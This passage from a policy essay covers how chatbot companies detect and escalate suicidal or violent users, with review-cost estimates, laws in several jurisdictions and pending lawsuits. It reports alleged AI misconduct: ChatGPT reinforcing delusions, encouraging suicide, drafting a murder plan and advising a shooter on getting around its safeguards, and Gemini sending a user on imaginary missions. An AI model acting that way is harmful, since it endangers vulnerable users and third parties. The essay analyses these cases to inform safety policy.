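The complaint over Gavalas's death describes something like the first half of this design. One label covered several dangers, and the software allegedly applied it 38 times in five weeks, a figure the Miami Herald also takes from the lawsuit. If the allegation is right, the second judgement was missing, and a general flag is of little use unless a person or a machine then works out what it means.

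The second judgement can't depend mainly on people either. If reviewers spent five minutes on each of the 1.8 million users with explicit suicidal signs, the work would take 150,000 hours a week, or 3,750 full-time staff. Strangers would also be reading the conversations of a vast number of suicidal people to check whether those people were dangerous. Software would therefore have to clear nearly all of these users before any human review. It could miss a threat to somebody else, because once it has labelled a conversation "suicidal", it may classify a brief threat to a former wife as part of the same despair.

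In Ikner's case, this design has an advantage over separate scores because his suicidal message could start the second check even if his later question seemed harmless. Soelberg's case would still be hard to detect unless the classifier counted a worsening delusion as an acute risk.

### Asking the user

When the assistant is unsure who is in danger, it can ask. After the despairing message and the question about a shooting, ChatGPT could have written, "You sounded very low just now. Are you thinking about hurting yourself, or other people?" A person planning an attack may lie, but some attackers are ambivalent and might answer truthfully. The assistant can also compare even a false answer with what the person asks next.

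On the day of the shooting, ChatGPT asked Ikner what he was planning to use a gun for. This was a nearly perfect safety question, but ChatGPT asked it so that it could recommend a suitable gun or ammunition.

A good question might have helped most with Soelberg, who was describing a fear. The assistant could have asked what he thought his mother was going to do and whether he felt he had to act first. His answers might have revealed a danger that no classifier could detect, and asking would at least have interrupted the agreement that was reinforcing his delusion. Zhou had already stated his intent, so the assistant didn't need to ask about it. Asking whether he really had guns could have helped the police, though he might have kept boasting.

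The design depends on the model that is talking to the user, and that model may be part of the problem. If Gemini did send Gavalas on imaginary missions, as his father alleges, it could not be relied on to ask sensibly whether he might hurt someone. A separate system outside the conversation should therefore prompt the question, and it should be able to move the user to another model if the first one keeps playing along.

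### Reviewers who know about both risks

People still have to decide the most serious cases, and their training affects what they notice. A suicide specialist may read Zhou's messages as despair after a breakup, while an investigator may see a stalker and overlook that he might kill himself when the police arrive. OpenAI already brings mental health and behavioural experts into difficult violence cases. It could also have a clinician and a threat assessment specialist review together every case that involves both risks, and require them to write down separately who may be in danger and what each person needs.

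This would be expensive but feasible if software first narrowed the cases. At twenty minutes each, the roughly 6,000 mixed cases in the calculation above would take 2,000 hours a week, enough work for 50 full-time pairs. With 24,000 harmless people in the group instead of 6,000, it would take 200 pairs. A company with more than a billion users can afford either, although it may have trouble finding qualified people willing to do this work all day.

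The pair could also recommend a better response than either specialist alone. For someone like Zhou, they could tell the police about his threats, the possible suicide risk and ChatGPT's replies, and suggest sending a mental health crisis team with the officers if one is available. They could also ask the police to check on the woman before anyone confronts him. For the abused wife who wishes her husband dead, they could leave the police out and have the assistant refer her to a domestic violence service as well as crisis resources.

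Combining separate scores, a clarifying question and paired reviewers seems the most promising approach to these cases. A single detector could still help with ambiguous messages, as long as its result alone never determines the response. The reviewers also have to be fast. Ikner asked about the country's reaction about two hours before the shooting. In that time, the software would have had to flag the question, two specialists to read it, and somebody to reach the campus police. The FBI passed on Zhou's records about six days before his arrest.

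## What laws and courts require of chatbot companies

Since 2025, American state legislatures have begun to require chatbot companies to respond when a user seems suicidal. The companies still mostly decide for themselves whether to tell the police about a user who threatens someone else. Plaintiffs in lawsuits over past attacks are asking judges to set the rules on violence, and the main precedent is a 1976 case about a psychotherapist. Canada has proposed a law that covers both suicide and violence.

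### Crisis protocols for companion chatbots

New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's, known as SB 243, in January 2026. Both cover "companion" chatbots but define them differently. New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, for instance by remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about feelings. California's covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, with exceptions such as customer service bots. ChatGPT probably fits California's definition, but OpenAI could argue that it falls outside New York's because it was designed as a general tool.

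| | New York | California (SB 243) | Canada (Bill C-34, proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty when a user expresses suicidal ideation or self-harm | Make reasonable efforts to detect it, and refer the user to crisis services | Refer the user to crisis services, under a protocol that also prevents suicide and self-harm content | Interrupt the exchange and direct the user to a service with a human available |
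| Duty when a user threatens others | None | None | The same as for suicide |
| Reporting | None | Protocol published online, and a yearly count of referrals to crisis services from July 2027 | Public safety plan, including any criteria for notifying the police |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for $1,000 per violation, or their actual damages if higher | Regulator, up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher |

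Neither New York's law nor California's requires a company to contact a parent, an ambulance or the police. A helpline banner would meet much of what New York's law requires. California's is stricter about what the chatbot itself says, so a company could break it by letting the model encourage suicide, even after showing a helpline number. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT did roughly this.

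California's yearly reports will go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention and should provide the first official counts of crisis referrals. They won't show how many users were in danger or contacted a helpline. A company could double its count without helping anyone new by lowering its classifier's threshold.

Washington and Oregon passed similar laws in early 2026, which take effect in January 2027. Neither appears to extend the crisis protocol to threats against other people. New York's original bill would have required a protocol for possible physical or financial harm to others, but legislators dropped both from the version that passed. One difficulty may have been where to refer users who might harm others, since no hotline for them is as well known as 988 is for suicidal Americans.

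### The therapist's duty to protect

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned him, decided he was rational and let him go. Two months later he killed her. Nobody had warned Tarasoff or her parents, and her parents sued.

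People ordinarily have no legal duty to stop one person from hurting another. An exception applies to someone who has a special relationship with the dangerous person, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court decided that a therapist has such a relationship with a patient. A therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the victim. That may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step.

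The defendants objected that therapists can't reliably predict violence and that patients won't speak freely without confidentiality. The court answered that it expected only ordinary professional skill from therapists, and that protecting another person from danger takes priority over confidentiality.

Later cases and legislation narrowed the duty. In 1980 the same court refused to hold a county liable for releasing a boy who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood and then killed one. California's legislature has since limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient communicates a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Other states' rules vary, and some permit therapists to give a warning but don't require it.

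California's courts also treat suicide differently from threats to others. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), an appeal court declined to make a psychiatrist warn the parents of a suicidal patient, partly because the only person at risk was the patient. OpenAI similarly reports threats to others but not suicidal adults. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's Supreme Court refused to impose a duty on pastors who had counselled a young man before his suicide, because they weren't professional therapists. That precedent helps companies whose chatbots aren't professional therapists either.

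### Whether the duty fits a chatbot company

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI told federal courts on 7 December that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn" about a patient who seriously threatens a readily identifiable person.

There are good reasons to agree, at least when a machine does the reading. A therapist chooses to treat a patient and can question them for months. A classifier scores the words of a billion strangers, and in the earlier calculation only one in 1,100 violence flags was real. If the duty began with a flag, companies would be responsible for an enormous number of people they knew almost nothing about. Tarasoff also made an exception to therapist-patient confidentiality, which the law otherwise protects strongly. ChatGPT users have no comparable privilege, so the company would take on a therapist's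 duty to disclose what they say without also having a therapist's duty to keep it confidential.

On the other side, the company may be the only one that knows about a threat, and reporting it takes little effort. The company also has more control over the user than a bystander does, since it can close the account and change what the chatbot writes. Its position becomes much closer to a therapist's once trained staff have read a conversation and concluded that it is dangerous. A duty to report would then not require the company to predict violence by machine, and the argument that it had no relationship with the user seems weak when its staff have already discussed that person.

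A duty that starts with human review seems the most defensible version, but it might not have applied to the Tumbler Ridge shooter. If she described violent scenarios without an identifiable victim, a California therapist who heard the same things might not have been liable. The duty would have applied much more clearly to Darren Zhou, who threatened a particular woman. In his case, it might have required more than OpenAI is known to have done, because a California therapist normally meets the duty by trying to warn both the victim and the police. OpenAI describes telling the police but not warning victims.

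Nobody knows whether therapists' duty to warn has saved lives. In a 2014 study, the economist Griffin Edwards compared states before and after they made the duty mandatory, and estimated that homicides rose by about 5%. The duty may have led patients to stop confiding, or therapists to avoid dangerous patients. But 5% of all homicides seems too large an effect for a rule that affects only people in therapy, so other differences between the states may explain some of it.

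### What a company may disclose in an emergency

American companies have no duty to report users' messages, but they may do so in an emergency. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, generally forbids providers of communication services from handing over the contents of users' messages. But a provider may give them to a government agency if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to "any person" requires disclosure without delay.

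"Any person" includes the user, so the exception would allow a company to call a city-run ambulance service for a user who is attempting suicide. OpenAI's policy of not referring suicidal adults is therefore a choice. The exception doesn't cover contacting friends or relatives, which is another reason for features like Trusted Contact to get the user's consent in advance.

Courts haven't settled whether the Act covers chatbots at all, since Congress wrote it with messages between people in mind. If the Act doesn't cover them, a company has even more freedom to disclose, and the main limits are state privacy laws and its own promises to users.

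Making these reports compulsory would raise a constitutional problem in the United States. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies acting on their own. If a law forced companies to scan private conversations for the police, a defendant could argue that the company had become the government's agent and that the evidence was inadmissible. Congress avoided this problem in its law on child sexual abuse material by requiring providers to report what they find but stating that they don't have to look for it.

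### Canada's response to Tumbler Ridge

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. Its section on chatbots, quoted in Geist's *Everything All At Once* (2026), would require a service to "immediately interrupt its interaction" with users who write that they are thinking about suicide, mean to hurt themselves or intend to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person. The service would also have to direct them to suitable crisis services that are available at that moment and let them talk to a human being.

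This threshold is very low for violence, because the user only has to express an intention and the threat needn't be credible or imminent. A tenant who writes that he'll murder his landlord arguably meets it. A needless interruption does far less harm than a police visit, but it may be the wrong reply to someone who is venting. The bill also gives suicide helplines and services for violent people the same role, although the latter are much harder to find. It is unclear about whether the assistant may continue the conversation afterwards, which matters because OpenAI tells its models never to quit a conversation with a suicidal user.

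The Canadian government decided against making companies report to the police. Companies would instead publish "the criteria and processes, if any" for deciding whether to notify the police of a risk of death or serious bodily harm, and the number of notifications they make. A review after five years would recommend whether to make notification compulsory. In the meantime, a new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*.

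These disclosures would fill several of the gaps in OpenAI's account of its referrals. Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argued for this approach in March and supports it, though he criticises much of the rest of the bill. He points out that the definition of a chatbot service depends on whether a system is "capable" of simulating a relationship, so it would cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini unless regulations exclude them.

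British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but thought it fell short of what the province had asked for, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In late September, after reports that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety that fall. *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), also from The Canadian Press, noted that it wasn't clear whether he meant this bill or something new.

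Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34) is not yet law. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) reported that a House of Commons committee would begin at least 16 hours of hearings in the week of 16 November. An opposition MP told the House that the government estimated the commission would need another 12 to 18 months or more to start work. According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), it may take years for every provision to come into force.

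### Arguments over compulsory reporting

Giansante argues that AI companies should have a legal duty to report instead of setting their own thresholds, just as banks must report suspicious transactions and health professionals must report certain dangerous patients. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, rejects the comparison. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, he writes that recognising violent intent means interpreting language and predicting behaviour, usually without a person's psychiatric history, criminal record or access to weapons. He expects a duty to overwhelm the police with ambiguous reports and to stop people from using chatbots to work through difficult feelings.

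Diab adds that the police already knew the Tumbler Ridge shooter well. Officers had attended several mental health calls at her home, doctors had hospitalised her against her will more than once, and police had seized guns from the household and later returned them to their lawful owner. This history weakens the claim that a report from OpenAI would have revealed a hidden danger, but it strengthens the case for reporting, because the police had context that OpenAI lacked.

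Some people propose a compromise in which companies would report to a body of trained threat assessors, who would decide what to pass to the police. Canada's banks already report to an agency of this kind. Diab accepts that this would reduce over-reporting, but objects that companies would still have to scan everyone's conversations to find what to report.

Privacy groups make the same objection to C-34 even without compulsory reports. Hannaford (2026), writing for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, argues that a company can't interrupt dangerous conversations without monitoring all of them, and that people will avoid sensitive subjects if they know this. According to the government's summary, services wouldn't have to monitor for all harmful content. Hannaford is right that in practice companies would have to monitor every conversation, since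 software can't react to a statement it hasn't processed. But a chatbot already has to process every message to answer it. Storing the results of that monitoring, showing them to staff or sending them to the police would be a bigger intrusion, and the duty to interrupt doesn't require any of those.

The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* warns that companies may read the duty to publish their referral criteria as encouragement to make them broad. The police could then receive private chats that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. Department of Justice Canada's own review, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights that the bill engages.

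The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research group, objects for another reason. It argues that a police report is a last resort, used only when harm is close, and that lawmakers should focus more on how companies design and test chatbots. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, told Global News that the country can protect people from imminent harm and respect privacy if the rules include "appropriate thresholds".

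The European Union already has a reporting duty that might apply to chatbot companies. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities when it learns of information that raises suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including a crime that is only likely to happen. Suspicion is a much lower threshold than the "imminent and credible" risk OpenAI uses. The Act rules out any general obligation to monitor users, so the duty covers only what the company happens to learn. It is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. A suicidal statement normally wouldn't trigger the duty, because attempting suicide isn't a crime in EU countries.

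### The main lawsuits

| Case | Main claims | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and other mental health cases against OpenAI, including Raine | Defective design, failure to warn users, negligence, wrongful death | One coordinated proceeding in California |
| Tumbler Ridge victims, families and British Columbia against OpenAI | Negligence, aiding and abetting | OpenAI has asked the courts to dismiss |
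| James Gates against OpenAI and Sam Altman | Nine claims over an alleged plot to murder him | Filed in November |
| A North Carolina couple against Google | Product liability over Gemini on a school laptop | Moved to federal court in California |

No court appears to have ruled after a trial on whether a chatbot company is liable for a user's suicide or violence.

In the suicide cases, "failure to warn" means failing to tell users and parents about the product's dangers. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the dispute is about whether the company should have warned the police. Product makers have a well-established duty to warn users, but a duty to warn the police about a customer would be new.

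OpenAI reported in February that a court had coordinated several of the mental health cases in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. Under California law, a design can be defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, so the parties usually argue over whether the company could have used a safer one. The Raines can point to the parental alerts OpenAI launched five months after Adam's death. OpenAI can answer that he broke its terms of use, that ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to get help, and that his troubles began before he used it. With some exceptions, courts have traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the chain of causation, so proving cause may be harder than proving a defect.

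The case against Google is unusual because the child had little choice about which chatbot to use. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports her parents' allegations that Gemini, on a school-issued Chromebook, drew their healthy 13-year-old into a "life-threatening obsession" and coached her in planning suicide.

Thirty new plaintiffs in September brought the number of claims against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting to 37 (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia (Proctor, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The location affects how much the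 plaintiffs could receive, because Canada's Supreme Court caps damages for pain and suffering, now at a little under C$500,000.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the shooter's account to the police, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*. If this is true, the plaintiffs need only argue that managers unreasonably overruled people who had read the chats, not that software should have predicted the attack. OpenAI says reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning".

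OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures are decent evidence against a claim of aiding and abetting. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that such a claim requires conscious, culpable participation in the wrong, and merely failing to stop users doesn't meet that standard. But the refusals could also support a negligence claim, since they suggest that OpenAI's system repeatedly detected that something was wrong.

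Outsiders may soon be able to read the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT and judge for themselves. Days before OpenAI's December motion, a federal judge refused to keep them entirely sealed and allowed only narrow redactions. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* cites a September Mother Jones report that ChatGPT had advised her on getting around its safeguards. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively, and publishing the conversations would help settle that too.

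Gates, who survived an alleged attempt on his life in 2025, sued OpenAI on 5 November, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026). His complaint alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his estranged wife's delusions that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing, then wrote her a "personalized plan" for killing him and escaping punishment (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*). Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* reports that OpenAI has banned the user and says it is cooperating with the police. This case depends less on Tarasoff than Tumbler Ridge does, because Gates can object to what ChatGPT wrote even if OpenAI had no duty to report anything.

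### Whether a chatbot's words are protected speech

If a chatbot's output counts as speech under the First Amendment, many of these claims are harder to win. Courts have long refused to treat the ideas in a book as a defective product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the publisher of a mushroom guide whose errors had made readers seriously ill.

The most important ruling on chatbots so far came in May 2025, in a mother's suit against Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, and she allowed product liability claims over the app's design, but not over the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the decision, and judges in California don't have to follow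 it.

Free-speech protection has limits. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court that covers North Carolina allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, and nobody has shown that OpenAI intended this. Even so, a plan written for one person about one victim looks more like assistance than like a book.

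Another federal law, Section 230, protects online services from liability for what other people post. It probably protects chatbot companies less, because their own models write the replies.

### How liability changes what companies look for

Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an advertisement by the law firm that represents the Raines, asks whether OpenAI had weighed the risk of not reporting or only the risk of reporting too much. OpenAI had explained that an unannounced police visit could distress a young person. Lawsuits push the other way, and possibly too far. In the earlier cost rule, sending the police was justified above a probability of 1% if a missed attack was 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A company, however, bears little of the cost of a false alarm, partly because the law protects good-faith disclosures. If it bore a hundredth of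 that cost but the full cost of a missed attack, its own threshold would be:

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 99) ≈ 0.01%

In the same example, 0.09% of violence flags were real. A company that cared only about liability would report all 120,000 people its software flagged each week without reading any of their conversations. OpenAI makes about 15 referrals a week, which shows that other considerations still outweigh liability, but a large verdict for the Tumbler Ridge families could change that.

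Liability can also discourage companies from monitoring chats for signs of danger. Much of the Tumbler Ridge case rests on the fact that OpenAI's software flagged the account and its staff discussed it. A company with no violence classifier would have had no flag, staff discussion or rejected recommendations for a plaintiff to find. It could still be negligent for not monitoring chats, but that is harder to prove. Online forums faced the same problem in 1995, when a New York court treated the service Prodigy as a publisher partly because it moderated posts. Congress passed Section 230 the next year, in part so that moderating wouldn't create liability.

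SB 243 and New York's law reduce this problem for suicide, because a company that ignores suicidal users breaks the law. American law has nothing similar for violence. A legislature could get much of the benefit by protecting companies that follow a published review procedure and record their reasons, even when their decisions turn out to be wrong. C-34 has a due diligence defence against its own penalties, though that wouldn't stop a victim from suing.

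### Limits from privacy law

Data-protection law restricts both detection and reporting, more so for suicide than for violence. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to information about a person's mental health. A company usually needs explicit consent to process it, and the exception for saving a life applies only when the person can't give consent. Scanning for threats against others doesn't necessarily involve health data, so a company in Europe could find it legally easier to look for dangerous users than for suicidal ones. Washington State also restricts the collection of health data without consent, but its new chatbot law requires companies to watch for suicidal ideation. Companies there will have to show that the detection is necessary for the service and store as little of the resulting data as they can.

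Canada's private-sector privacy law lets a company disclose a user's information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. The company must then tell the user in writing without delay, if the user is alive. A separate exception for crimes that are about to happen doesn't require this, so a company can probably report a violent user without telling them, but it must tell a suicidal user if it discloses their information to get them help.
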